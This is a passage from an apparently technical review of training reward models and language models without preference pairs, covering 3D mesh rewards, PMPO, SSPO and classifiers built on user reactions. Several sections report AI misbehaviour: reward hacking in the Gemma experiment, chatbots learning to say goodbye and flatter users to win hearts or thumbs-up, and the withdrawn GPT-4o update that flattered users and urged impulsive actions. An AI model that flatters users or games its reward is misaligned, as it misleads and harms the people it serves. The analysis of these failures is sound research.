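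The theorem does not cover the Bradley–Terry loss, the usual loss for training a reward model on pairs, and the divergence may not reflect that loss at all. If 0 is paired with 3 and 1 with 4 in the earlier example, a score head that returns minus the embedding ranks both pairs correctly by a margin of 3 and has a pair loss of 0.049, while a head that returns the embedding itself ranks both wrongly and has a pair loss of 3.049. The divergence is 6.03 in both cases.

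Even the limited result depends on conditions that may not hold in practice. It assumes that good and bad meshes share one distribution of prompts, which rules out prompt mismatch. It also requires an encoder chosen in advance, but training selects one that gives a high estimate on the sampled meshes themselves. C grows as the cosine approaches zero, because a small change in a small cosine changes its logarithm a lot. The bound is therefore loosest for well-separated groups, which training aims to produce.

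### Steering a generator with the reward

DreamCS is the system that uses RewardCS during generation. At every step of score distillation it subtracts the reward, multiplied by a weight α, from the ordinary loss:

L = L_SDS − α r_θ(mesh, prompt)

The reward's weight rises from 10 to 20 over the run, so the image model forms the rough shape before the reward takes full effect. In a test with fixed weights, the geometry was vague at 0 and 10 and distorted at 50 and 100.

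Many generators store an object as a neural network that returns a density for each point in space. DreamCS converts this into a mesh with DMTet, which is differentiable, so gradients from the reward can update the original network. It then merges neighbouring triangles that face nearly the same way until the mesh fits the 256 patches of 64 triangles that the encoder needs. The conversion adds computing time only for generators that do not already use meshes.

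Each run produces one object for one prompt, so the guidance, like a comparison, depends only on differences in reward within that prompt. The ratings make it possible to train RewardCS on unrelated objects, but their absolute level does not affect the guidance.

### Results on MVDream

The most direct comparison uses MVDream, whose image model generates several matching views of an object at once. Zou and colleagues ran it without a reward and with each kind of guidance. Thirty people rated the results from 0 to 5, and a separate study with 60 people measured the share of objects with extra faces.

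| Guidance | Match to prompt | 3D plausibility | Match of geometry and texture | Share with extra faces |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2.90 | 2.87 | 2.91 | 0.52 |
| Reward3D | 3.04 | 3.15 | 3.07 | 0.44 |
| DreamDPO | 3.15 | 3.19 | 3.00 | 0.43 |
| RewardCS | 3.21 | 3.72 | 3.59 | 0.30 |
| Reward3D and RewardCS | 3.41 | 3.51 | 3.54 | 0.28 |

RewardCS raised plausibility, where one would expect a 3D reward to help, by about half a point more than either of the other methods did. Its lead over DreamDPO in matching the prompt was only 0.06. Adding Reward3D improved the match to the prompt but reduced plausibility, so the two rewards partly conflict.

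The extra-face study covered 60 prompts. With one object per prompt, a share near 0.4 has a standard error of about 0.06, so the gap between 0.30 and 0.43 is not conclusive alone. But RewardCS also had the lowest share of objects with extra faces among the single rewards on DreamFusion, at 0.41 compared with 0.50 for DreamDPO and 0.53 for Reward3D, and it did better than Reward3D on three other generators. These consistent results make a real effect likely.

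RewardCS's advantage was much smaller on TRELLIS, a newer generator that produces 3D objects directly instead of relying on score distillation. MiniCPM-o, a vision-language model, rated plausibility on TRELLIS at 3.43 with RewardCS and 3.35 with Reward3D, compared with 4.05 and 3.35 on MVDream. Presumably, a generator trained on 3D data makes fewer geometric errors for the reward to correct.

The Geometry-Asset Alignment score (GA), one of the automatic measures, deserves little weight because it is itself a version of RewardCS, trained on about 10,000 other meshes. A generator guided by one version of a model will tend to do well under another that shares its design and rating method, although Zou and colleagues call GA an independent evaluator. They criticize Reward3D on similar grounds, because its training aimed at a high score on ImageReward, a reward model for pictures. In the first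 version of the paper, from 2025, they found that Reward3D raised MVDream's ImageReward score from −0.52 to 1.95, while RewardCS raised it only to −0.43, and they attributed the Reward3D result to overfitting. The final version's main comparison replaces ImageReward with CLIP, a measure of how well pictures match a text, but keeps GA.

The other image-based measures are inconclusive. RewardCS and DreamDPO practically tied on VisionReward, scoring −2.11 and −2.13 (higher is better). RewardCS had a clearer lead on CLIP, with 0.29 against 0.23.

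### Removing the separation term

An ablation compared four versions of RewardCS, each trained with a different value of λ and then used to guide MVDream. The silhouette score measures how well the embeddings of good and bad meshes form separate clusters. It ranges from −1 to 1, and higher is better.

| λ | Silhouette score | GA | User-rated plausibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.21 | 1.97 | 2.48 |
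| 0.5 | 0.38 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 2.95 | 3.69 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 1.26 | 2.06 |

The separation term made a large difference, and the best value of its weight λ was 1. The higher user ratings are evidence that the term helped, whereas better clusters are expected because the term directly rewards them. At λ = 10 the clusters remained well separated, but the generated objects were the worst of all. This would be expected if the term overwhelmed the squared error and erased differences within each group.

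The result without the term is harder to explain. Its plausibility rating of 2.48 is below the 2.87 that MVDream received with no reward, so guidance from a model trained on the same scores made the objects worse. Regression on ratings is a common way to train a reward model and should not normally do harm. Perhaps the model without the term failed to learn the scores, or perhaps it predicted them well for finished meshes but gave poor directions for improving one. The ablation does not include prediction errors, which could help distinguish these explanations. It shows that the term helped this regression model, but not that a well-tuned one would need it.

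The numbers for λ = 1 are identical to those in the 2025 version of the paper, which used about 14,000 meshes. The ablation therefore probably used that smaller dataset, and the effect of the term might differ with 30,000.

Another check compared the full model's scores with Llama-Mesh's on 200 newly generated objects. The average squared difference was only 0.06, on a scale from 0 to 5. Zou and colleagues take this as a sign that RewardCS generalises well, and it does show that the model can handle new objects. But human raters had corrected Llama-Mesh's scores, which were too high. If those corrections had been large for objects like these, a model that had learned from them should differ more from Llama-Mesh. RewardCS may therefore reflect Llama-Mesh's original scoring more than the human corrections.

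Zou and colleagues also generated 100 pairs of objects, with one object in each pair from a prompt that included defects, such as holes and cracks, and the other from a prompt without them. They could have counted how often RewardCS scores the intact object higher, but they again measured its agreement with Llama-Mesh.

### Why the comparison does not isolate pairing

RewardCS differs from its rivals in almost every respect.

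| Method | Source of preferences | What the reward model examines | Use of pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward3D | 25,000 expert comparisons | Rendered views and prompt | In training the reward model |
| DreamDPO | An existing reward model for images | Rendered views and prompt | During generation |
| RewardCS | Scores for over 30,000 meshes | Mesh and prompt | None |

Two systems with the same reward model can perform differently because of how they apply it. Leng and colleagues compared DreamReward with their own method on MVDream, using Reward3D in both. Agreement with the prompt, as judged by a vision-language model, was 74.4 percent with DreamReward and 90.6 percent with their method, although the other measures barely differed.

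RewardCS most likely does better because it scores the mesh itself. Its largest gains were in plausibility and extra faces, which are faults of shape that pictures can hide however the training data are organised. To measure the effect of pairing, one would train the same encoder twice on a set of paired meshes, once with the Bradley–Terry loss on the pairs and once with the RewardCS loss on the split pairs. A third run on single meshes with different prompts would show how much worse the model does without shared prompts. Zou and colleagues did not run these tests.

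*Sculpting NeRF Geometry* (Moore, Gong and Hodgkinson, 2026), a later project, shows that a 3D reward model can learn from a small number of pairs. It used EG3D, which generates human faces that look realistic in pictures but often have grooves and bumps in their underlying shapes. One person looked at two to six shapes at a time and picked the best and the worst, which produced 4,346 pairs. The reward model's input is the density of the face at each point in space, without a mesh or pictures. It ranked the preferred shape higher in 91 percent of new pairs from the same generator. After EG3D was fine-tuned with this reward, users preferred the new shapes to the old ones in 74.4 percent of comparisons, but image quality fell somewhat.

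Moore and colleagues considered the Cauchy–Schwarz loss but decided they did not need it. EG3D takes no prompt, so any two faces can form a pair, which made comparisons "trivially obtainable". The case for RewardCS is therefore strongest where prompts vary widely and each has only one object, as in collections like Objaverse. When a developer can generate several objects for each prompt, pairs take more computing time but remain possible. Moore and colleagues list other 3D projects whose paired datasets contain 5,000 to 25,000 comparisons.

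### Other routes to 3D preferences

Later researchers have discussed RewardCS, but most have taken other approaches. *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models* (2025), a survey, presents it as a scalable way to reduce the need for preference-labelled data. This is slightly misleading, since every mesh in 3D-MeshPref has a score and only the pairs are missing. Leng and colleagues object to training any reward model on 3D data, because score distillation was attractive for not needing such data. Their method uses existing reward models and makes pairs during generation, much as DreamDPO does.

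*A Cross-Model VLM-Judge Protocol for Single-Image 3D Mesh Quality* (2026) uses paired comparisons but replaces the human annotators with a vision-language model. The model looks at two meshes made from the same picture and chooses the better one. It judges each pair in both orders, and the protocol discards any verdict that changes with the order. One of the scoring methods the paper tests is a Bradley–Terry model fitted to these verdicts, which uses five simple features such as whether the surface is closed. If a model can supply comparisons cheaply, the cost of human annotation is a weaker argument for unpaired data, although someone still has to generate two meshes for each input.

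Some qualities of a 3D shape can also be checked without learned preferences. *Mesh-Pro* (2026) trains a mesh generator with rewards calculated by fixed rules. One rule sends rays at the object from several directions to find broken surfaces, and another measures the distance between the generated mesh and the input shape. *DSO* (2025) uses a physics simulator to score whether an object would stay upright. The same scored objects can train a generator either with DPO, after forming pairs, or with direct reward optimization, a new loss that needs no pairs. The objects and the source of the scores stay fixed while the loss changes, and the RewardCS experiments lack this kind of control.

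## Learning when only good, only bad or very few labels exist

The methods for language models described so far use both good and bad responses, but some sources supply only one kind. A heart button records only approval, and a collection of reported failures contains only bad responses. KTO's class weights can make up for a shortage of one label but not for its absence. In other cases, a developer may have a few hundred comparisons and many thousands of responses that nobody has judged.

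### Separate objectives for good and bad labels

Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, derive a method called PMPO, whose good and bad halves each work alone. They treat success as an event S, which response y to prompt x brings about with probability p(S|x,y). The policy should make success as likely as possible, so they maximise

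log Σ_y π(y|x) p(S|x,y)

The sum covers every possible response, and which of them will lead to success is hidden. *Expectation–maximisation* (EM), a standard method for problems with hidden variables, starts from an identity that holds for any distribution q over responses:

log Σ_y π(y|x) p(S|x,y) = E_q log( π(y|x) p(S|x,y) / q(y|x) ) + KL( q ‖ π(·|x,S) )

Here π(·|x,S) is the distribution of the policy's successful responses. A KL divergence is never negative, so the first term on the right is a lower bound on the objective. EM then alternates between two steps. In the first, the policy equals the reference model, and we choose the q that makes the KL term zero:

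q(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) p(S|x,y) / t

where t is the share of the reference model's responses that succeed. This is DDRO's target, p⁺. In the second step, q stays fixed and the policy changes to raise the lower bound. Only one part of the bound depends on the policy:

J⁺ = E⁺ log π_θ(y|x)

Maximising J⁺ is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the good responses.

To use bad labels, Abdolmaleki and colleagues write the probability of success as one minus the probability of failure. By DDRO's mixture equation, p⁺ = (π_ref − (1 − t)p⁻)/t. Putting this into J⁺ gives

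E⁺ log π_θ = (1/t) E_ref log π_θ − ((1 − t)/t) E⁻ log π_θ

where E_ref is the average over the reference model's own responses. For a single prompt, we can multiply by t/(1 − t) without changing the best policy. The average over the reference model's responses is also −KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ) plus a constant. The result is an objective that needs only bad labels:

J⁻ = −E⁻ log π_θ(y|x) − β KL( π_ref ‖ π_θ ), with β = 1/(1 − t)

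The two models appear in the reverse order from the KL penalty in RLHF. In DDRO's three-response example, t was 0.6, so β is 2.5. J⁻ is then highest when the responses have probabilities of 0.667, 0.2 and 0.133, the same as under p⁺. With unlimited data, bad labels and a reference model therefore determine the same target as good labels do.

PMPO combines the two halves with a weight α between 0 and 1:

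J = α E⁺ log π_θ − (1 − α) E⁻ log π_θ − β KL( π_ref ‖ π_θ )

In practice, β is a single setting for all prompts.

### Where the lost probability goes

Suppose the reference model gives a bad response a probability of 0.5 and two acceptable ones 0.4 and 0.1. Training on the bad label alone lowers the bad response's probability, say to 0.1. The term −log π_θ for the bad response has the same value wherever the freed 0.4 goes, even if it all goes to gibberish.

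The KL term differs between these cases. It is 0.511 if the two acceptable responses share the freed probability in their original 4 to 1 ratio, 0.644 if the less likely one gets all of it, and 0.805 if all of it goes to gibberish that the reference model practically never writes. The reference model thus provides the information that would otherwise have come from a good label.

It also sets how far the bad response's probability should fall. Half of the reference model's responses are bad here, so the exact β is 2, and the best policy has probabilities of 0, 0.8 and 0.2. With β at 4, the bad response keeps a probability of 0.333. With β at 1.5, the objective has no maximum, because lowering the bad response's probability always raises the objective by more than the KL term reduces it. The exact β is never below 1, since the share of bad responses can't exceed 100 percent.

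No single β suits every prompt. If β is 2 and bad responses make up 80 percent of the reference model's output for some prompt, the best policy still produces them 60 percent of the time. If they make up only 10 percent, the exact β would be 10, and a β of 2 pushes their probability down without limit. DDRO's single share t causes a similar problem.

The path training takes to these optima also matters. A language model computes probabilities from raw scores, called *logits*. Lowering the log probability of one response raises the logits of the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely of them gains the most. For example, if a bad response has probability 0.01 and two others have 0.79 and 0.20, one gradient step of size 1 on the logits changes the three probabilities to 0.002, 0.875 and 0.123. The last response loses more than a third of its probability even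 though nobody marked it as bad.

This is the *squeezing effect*. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), it grows stronger as the bad response becomes less likely, and *SPS* (2026) extends the analysis from single tokens to whole responses. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* uses the effect to explain why running DPO for too long can make even the preferred responses less likely. The KL term has no gradient at the start of training, so it does not prevent the effect on the first step, but it later moves the third response's probability back toward its initial value.

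An earlier method used a different anchor. In *Negating Negatives*, Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) wanted to train on harmful responses alone, because the preferred responses in the data they examined were often barely less harmful than the others, and some were toxic. Removing the good response from DPO leaves a loss of log(1 + (π_θ/π_ref)^β), which only makes bad responses less likely and can ruin the model. They therefore have the model write several responses to the same prompt and use the average log ratio of these as the anchor, in place of the good response's log ratio. They report less harmful output than DPO's, with comparable quality. But the method has to generate text, and each bad response is again loosely paired with other responses to the same prompt.

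### Experiments with one kind of label

The clearest test of PMPO without pairs is a robotics task in which a simulated arm has to stack blocks. The data contain 140,000 recorded attempts. Abdolmaleki and colleagues trained a network to estimate the value of each action and used it to label actions in the first 40,000 attempts as good or bad. Each situation had one action and one label, so there were no pairs.

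Minimising KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ) means raising the average log probability of the reference policy's actions, so the KL term became imitation of all 140,000 attempts. Unlabelled data therefore replaced the reference model.

| Training signal | Average reward |
| --- | --- |
| Imitation of all attempts | 24 |
| Good labels | 27 |
| Good labels and imitation | 26 |
| Bad labels and imitation | 77 |
| Good labels, bad labels and imitation | 93 |

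Bad labels more than tripled the reward from imitation, while good labels added almost nothing unless bad labels were also used. The early attempts contained few successes, and Abdolmaleki and colleagues say they built the dataset to make the effect strong. The result shows that pairs are unnecessary when there is plenty of unlabelled behaviour to show what is normal, but it doesn't show that bad labels are usually more useful than good ones.

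On simulated control tasks such as making a humanoid walk, they varied β from 0 to 2. Training on only bad labels needed a β above 1, as the derivation predicts, while training on only good labels worked at every value. When they used both labels and set α to 0.5, results were best with β above 0.5. DPO, trained on the best and worst of four actions, also did well when the policy chose from a fixed list of actions. With continuous actions, it needed a β of 20 to stay stable, which made it slow and led to worse policies.

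The language experiment trained Gemma 2B on 500,000 prompts. The model wrote four responses to each, and a reward model ranked them, with the top two labeled good and the bottom two bad. Training on either label alone improved the model, and training on both improved it faster. Using both was competitive with DPO trained on the best and worst responses, but it was also the quickest to exploit the reward model. Its win rate against the original Gemma, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell.

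We can learn little from this experiment about alignment without comparisons. Although PMPO's loss did not need pairs, the labels came from a reward model trained on human preference pairs. Every prompt also had both good and bad responses.

The method also depends on a good estimate of the KL term. For a language model, Abdolmaleki and colleagues compute this term exactly over all possible next tokens, but only along responses that the reference model wrote. A developer who can't access the reference model's probabilities needs many of its responses, as in the robot task.

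### Wrong answers in mathematics and logic

Bad-only training has since had larger tests in mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems. The model wrote eight answers to each problem, and they updated it on only the correct answers, only the wrong ones or both. The table shows the percentage of problems with at least one correct answer in 1 or 256 attempts.

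| Training | MATH, 1 | MATH, 256 | AIME 2025, 1 | AIME 2025, 256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, with GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, correct answers at one-tenth weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training on wrong answers nearly matched GRPO on the first attempt and kept the variety that was lost when training on correct answers. This pattern is clear on MATH, but AIME has only 30 problems, so its 256-attempt results differ by just a few problems.

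Under the squeezing effect, penalties should reduce variety. The likely reason they didn't here is that the model had just written these wrong answers itself, so few of them were very improbable, and the penalties stopped once the mistakes did. Neither safeguard applies when a model is trained on a fixed collection of another model's failures.

Penalising errors can only promote answers that the model already tends to give. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B, using problems the model could already solve and problems it could not. On MATH500, its score rose from 40.8 to 68.7 after training on wrong answers only, 70.3 on correct answers only and 71.0 on both. On SynLogic, a set of hard logic puzzles, the score started at 1.5 and stayed there after training on wrong answers only. Correct answers alone raised it to 24.8, and both kinds raised it to 42.6. Llama 3.1 8B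 showed the same pattern on the puzzles.

The usefulness of bad examples also varies during training. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) found a critical phase in which each additional bad example could improve accuracy ten times as much as an additional good one. Near-misses were the most useful bad examples.

### Provisional labels from a few pairs

Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization (SSPO) starts from a small set of pairs and a large set of unlabeled single responses. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* puts the price of an expert comparison at $10 to $30. At that rate, labeling the 61,135 pairs in UltraFeedback would cost at least $600,000, and labeling 1 percent of them would cost at least $6,000.

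SSPO trains on the pairs with the loss of SimPO, whose reward is β times the average log probability per token:

r_θ(x,y) = (β/|y|) log π_θ(y|x)

where |y| is the length of the response in tokens. At each training step, SSPO collects the rewards of the preferred and dispreferred responses in the current batch of pairs and estimates the two distributions by kernel density estimation. It then picks the threshold δ with the smallest expected error:

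P(good) · P(r⁺ < δ) + P(bad) · P(r⁻ > δ)

If good and bad rewards are equally common and normally distributed around 1 and −1 respectively, each with a standard deviation of 1, the best δ is 0. This threshold misclassifies 16 percent of each group.

SSPO provisionally labels an unlabelled response good if its reward is above δ and bad if it is below. It then applies BCO's loss using these labels, which come from the policy itself, and multiplies each response's loss by the assumed share of responses with that label, normally one half. To keep the labels stable, SSPO standardises the rewards and uses a moving average of δ.

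### What the threshold theorem assumes

The paper proves that a reward threshold can, with high probability, separate all the good responses in the pairs from all the bad ones. The proof assumes that the rewards in each group are independent samples from a distribution with thin tails, such as a normal distribution, and that the average reward is higher for good responses by a wide enough margin.

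For 611 pairs, a standard deviation of 1 and a probability of 95 percent, the bound requires the two averages to be 9 standard deviations apart. With 6,113 pairs it requires about 10, because larger samples include more extreme values. In the example above, the averages were only 2 apart. The theorem therefore covers a model that already separates good from bad almost perfectly and has little need for more labels.

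It also covers only the responses in the pairs. The unlabelled responses answer other prompts, and comparing two responses to the same prompt does not make rewards comparable across prompts. SimPO's reward makes this worse because it has no reference model to correct for how predictable a text is. With β at 10, a response whose tokens have a typical probability of 0.8 has a reward of −2.2, and one with a typical probability of 0.5 has −6.9. A predictable text such as a recipe may therefore score above the threshold, and a less predictable one such as a poem below it, regardless of their quality.

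### How wrong labels reinforce themselves

Suppose δ is 0 and a good response has a reward of −0.2. SSPO labels it bad and pushes its reward down, with a weight of 0.45 before the other factors. The correct label would have pushed it up with a weight of 0.55. On the next pass its reward is lower, so the wrong label looks more certain. The paper calls this risk *confirmation bias*.

The weight is largest at the threshold, where the labels are least reliable. A response with a reward of 3 has a weight of only 0.05. The paper describes a strong push for responses far from the threshold, but its gradient formula does not support that.

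SSPO's main safeguard is a schedule that starts with all the weight on the pairs and gradually shifts weight to the provisional labels. The pairs' weight never falls below their share of the data, which is 2.9 percent with 611 pairs and 20,786 unlabelled responses. The schedule helped modestly. For Mistral-7B-Instruct with 10 percent of UltraFeedback's pairs, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 30.0 percent with the schedule, 29.3 percent with a fixed weight of one half on the pairs, and 27.5 percent with a fixed weight of one tenth.

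The paper also tested the method on a toy task in which a small model had to learn to prefer short words to long ones from pairs with some labels swapped. With ten pairs and 10 percent of them swapped, SSPO reached 84.0 percent accuracy and DPO 69.5 percent. With half of them swapped, SSPO still reached 75.7 percent, but this is not good evidence of robustness, because pairs with half their labels swapped contain no information about which word is better. That accuracy must have come from chance or the choice of training settings, and it fell to 56.3 percent with 100 pairs, half of them swapped.

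### Results with 1 percent of the pairs or more

The main experiments used 1 or 10 percent of UltraFeedback as pairs. The unlabelled responses came from UltraChat, a collection of conversations made for supervised fine-tuning. Two further baselines added supervised fine-tuning on those responses to DPO and to SimPO, which amounts to labelling every response good. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Mistral-7B-Instruct.

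| Training | 1 percent of pairs | 10 percent of pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 17.0 | 18.0 |
| SimPO | 13.2 | 18.1 |
| DPO and supervised fine-tuning | 26.5 | 29.5 |
| SimPO and supervised fine-tuning | 25.1 | 27.3 |
| SSPO | 26.7 | 30.0 |

The paper's main claim is that SSPO with 611 pairs beat DPO with ten times as many by 8.7 points. But DPO with supervised fine-tuning did almost as well as SSPO, so most of the gain came from the UltraChat responses. SSPO beat SimPO with supervised fine-tuning by 1.6 and 2.7 points, which is the fairest measure of the provisional labels because both methods use the same reward and data. Even this gain depends on a well-chosen setting, since changing the assumed share of good responses from 0.5 to 0.1 or 0.9 lowered SSPO's score by more than 4 points.

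The plain DPO baseline also had very little training. It made one pass through 611 pairs in batches of 64, or about ten updates, whereas SSPO made two passes through more than 21,000 records.

On Llama 3 8B, SSPO scored close to SimPO with 1 percent of the pairs (14.8 against 14.3) and clearly higher only with 10 percent (20.7 against 13.0). Scores on MT-Bench, a test of longer conversations, barely differed between SSPO and DPO for either model. One of the paper's examples suggests that the SSPO model learned how to format answers from the extra data. Asked how to sew on a button, it gave a numbered guide with a list of supplies, in the format of a similar UltraChat response, while the KTO model gave two vague sentences.

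With all 61,135 pairs, SSPO reached 32.4 percent on Mistral. A hundredfold increase in pairs therefore added 5.7 points, while the UltraChat responses added 9.5 points to DPO with 611 pairs. The paper does not include a model trained on UltraChat with no pairs, so the contribution of those first 611 pairs is unknown.

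## Text reward models trained on single ratings

Unlike an implicit reward, a separate reward model can give a response any score. RewardCS is such a model for 3D shapes. For text, an ordinary classifier that labels one response at a time is enough, and its logit serves as the reward. How well this works depends on how developers use the reward and where the labels come from.

### When the right order is enough

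One common use of a reward model is *best-of-N sampling*, in which a language model writes N responses to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest reward. Rewards of 3, 2 and 1 lead to the same choice as rewards of 100, 2 and −50. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) therefore argues that a reward model needs only *order consistency*, which means ranking responses as the true reward would. Order consistency is enough for best-of-N sampling but not for the RLHF objective, where doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

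Their classifier learns from preference pairs split into single responses. If it misclassifies 10 percent of the preferred responses and 15 percent of the others, it classifies both responses correctly in at least 75 percent of the pairs, and in those pairs it gives the preferred response the higher score. The share of correctly ordered pairs is usually above 75 percent, because a pair can still be ordered correctly when one response is misclassified.

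The classifier estimates a response's chance of beating a random opponent. Suppose a model writes three responses to a prompt equally often, with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the Bradley–Terry model holds. The responses win 70, 50 and 30 percent of the time against a random opponent from the same model, which gives logits of 0.87, 0 and −0.87. The gaps between the logits are slightly smaller than those between the true rewards, but the order is the same because a higher reward improves the odds against every opponent. Sun and colleagues also prove that the logit is never lower than the true reward minus a constant, although this bound alone would not guarantee the order.

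All of this requires the responses to be compared against the same opponents. If the responses to a second prompt have rewards of 12, 11 and 10 and are compared only with each other, their logits are also 0.87, 0 and −0.87. Best-of-N is unaffected because it only compares responses to the same prompt.

### What comparisons across prompts add

A separate reward model has no Z(x) to cancel, so annotators could compare an answer about cooking with one about tax law. Such comparisons would determine the reward levels that ordinary pairs leave undetermined. In the example, responses to the second prompt would be preferred to nearly all those to the first, and the logits would reflect this.

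Sun and colleagues argue for comparing responses to different prompts mainly because annotators would make fewer mistakes. They assume that an annotator picks the better response with probability σ(aΔ), where Δ is the gap between the true rewards and a is the annotator's skill. If a is 1 and the rewards for each prompt are normally distributed with a variance of 1, annotators label 67.5 percent of same-prompt pairs correctly. If the average reward also varies between prompts, with a variance of 3, the gap between responses to different prompts is twice as large on average, and annotators label 77.8 percent of these pairs correctly.

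This assumes that people can see a given gap equally well whether or not the prompts match, which is doubtful when they compare a poem with tax advice. Some of the extra correct labels also show only that one prompt tends to get better responses than another, which doesn't help in choosing between responses to the same prompt.

### Classifiers and Bradley–Terry models in 12,000 runs

Sun and colleagues tested these ideas in more than 12,000 runs using Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, each with and without supervised fine-tuning. Each model generated ten responses to every training prompt in the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of Anthropic-HH, about 42,000 prompts in each part. They simulated annotators with an existing reward model, treating its scores as the true rewards and making annotation errors more frequent when two scores were close.

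The reward models were small and took fixed embeddings from Gemma 2B as input. The Bradley–Terry model was a three-layer neural network. The classifier was either a similar network or LightGBM, which combines many decision trees. Sun and colleagues used each model to select the best of 500 responses to each of about 2,300 test prompts per dataset, then measured how much this selection improved the true reward.

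| What varied | Range | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong labels, with 40,000 comparisons | 5 to 38 percent | Bradley–Terry better below about 10 percent, classifiers more robust above it |
| Number of comparisons, with skill a = 1 | 5,000 to 40,000 | Classifiers better throughout |
| Prompts of the two responses, with 40,000 comparisons and a = 1 | Same or different | Different prompts better |

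The second and third tests used a skill level near the noisy end of the range, so they don't show what happens when labels are accurate.

Comparisons across prompts helped most when responses to the same prompt were similar. When each same-prompt pair consisted of the two middle-ranked responses out of ten, training often failed to produce a useful reward model, and comparisons across prompts helped a great deal. They made little difference when each pair consisted of the best and worst responses. Randomly chosen pairs had reward gaps close to those of the middle-ranked pairs, which suggests that ordinary preference data has the same weakness.

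The simulated annotator limits these conclusions. It gives every response a number, so it can compare responses to different prompts as easily as responses to the same prompt, and the result may not carry over to people. The classifiers were also trained on both responses from every comparison, so their success shows that reward modelling can work without the Bradley–Terry loss, but doesn't show that comparisons are unnecessary.

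In an appendix to their work on Love reactions, Han and colleagues tested how training on single responses instead of pairs affects accuracy. They randomly removed one response from each pair in Anthropic's helpfulness data and trained a classifier on the rest. The classifier was about 3 percent less accurate at ranking new pairs than a Bradley–Terry model trained on the full pairs, and the gap became marginal beyond 100,000 training samples. This result, which used human labels, shows that classifiers are not better in general. But removing one response from each pair reduced accuracy only slightly when the good and bad labels came from the same mix of prompts, which random removal ensures.

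### Predicting Love reactions

With users' reactions, there is no such assurance about the mix of prompts. Han and colleagues trained their Love classifier, based on Llama 3 8B, on a million messages, each with up to ten turns of conversation. They raised the share of messages with a heart from 0.1 percent to 10 percent, which adds about 4.7 to every logit and doesn't change how the messages rank.

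They chose the heart partly because it best predicted whether users would stay. A ten-point larger share of hearts on a user's first day went with 8 percent higher odds that the user was still active in the second week. The same increase went with 5 percent higher odds for thumbs-up and 7 percent lower odds for thumbs-down. These are correlations, and people who already like a product may both press hearts and come back.

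On 5,000 later conversations, the classifier scored a random message with a heart above a random message without one 85 percent of the time. Part of this accuracy may come from recognising the kind of conversation. If 70 percent of hearted messages and 20 percent of other messages came from warm, personal chats, a classifier that detected only such chats would reach 75 percent. The correlation of 0.95 with live results is better evidence, because all ten versions of the chatbot answered the same 10,000 prompts.

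In the live tests, Han and colleagues compared three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight training gave to the Love classifier.

| Weight on Love | Change in rate of Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Responses with "bye" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The 95 percent confidence intervals run from 0.7 to 18.7 percent for the smaller gain and from 18.7 to 37.4 percent for the larger. They treat every prompt as independent, but one user can send many prompts, so the true uncertainty is probably greater. In absolute terms, a gain of 28 percent is 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages.

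The goodbyes came from the training data, where messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive a heart. Both Love-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the version with the higher weight sometimes answered unclear messages with repeated goodbyes. The classifier was poor at telling factual responses from false ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style.

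### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. The company says this signal is often useful because "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". But it believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It adds that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses, likely amplifying the shift we saw".

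This claim is narrower than saying that thumbs-up data caused the problem. OpenAI presents it as an early assessment and says that changes to memory and the use of fresher data may also have contributed. It doesn't explain how it turned the thumbs into a reward, so it is unclear whether the signal came from a classifier like Meta's. In a shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

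The episode is also only weak evidence that paired comparisons would have prevented the problem. Before release, OpenAI tests a new model on a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and their usage. The results for this update looked good overall, although OpenAI does not report each measure separately. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users seemed to like the model.

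### User signals as a secondary reward

A later Meta project gave user reactions a smaller role. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained classifiers to predict several reactions, including a thumbs-up and whether the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes. In a small study, these two classifiers largely agreed with a reward model trained on pairs. But the team judged both unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning, for four reasons.

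- Users often leave a clarifying question unrated and reward the final answer, so the classifier prefers long answers to questions.
- Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and goodbyes are common. The classifier then learns to favour flattery.
- The ratio of positive to negative labels differs between activities, such as romantic role-play and image generation. The classifier can score the activity instead of the response, which is the problem that BCO's prompt weight addresses.
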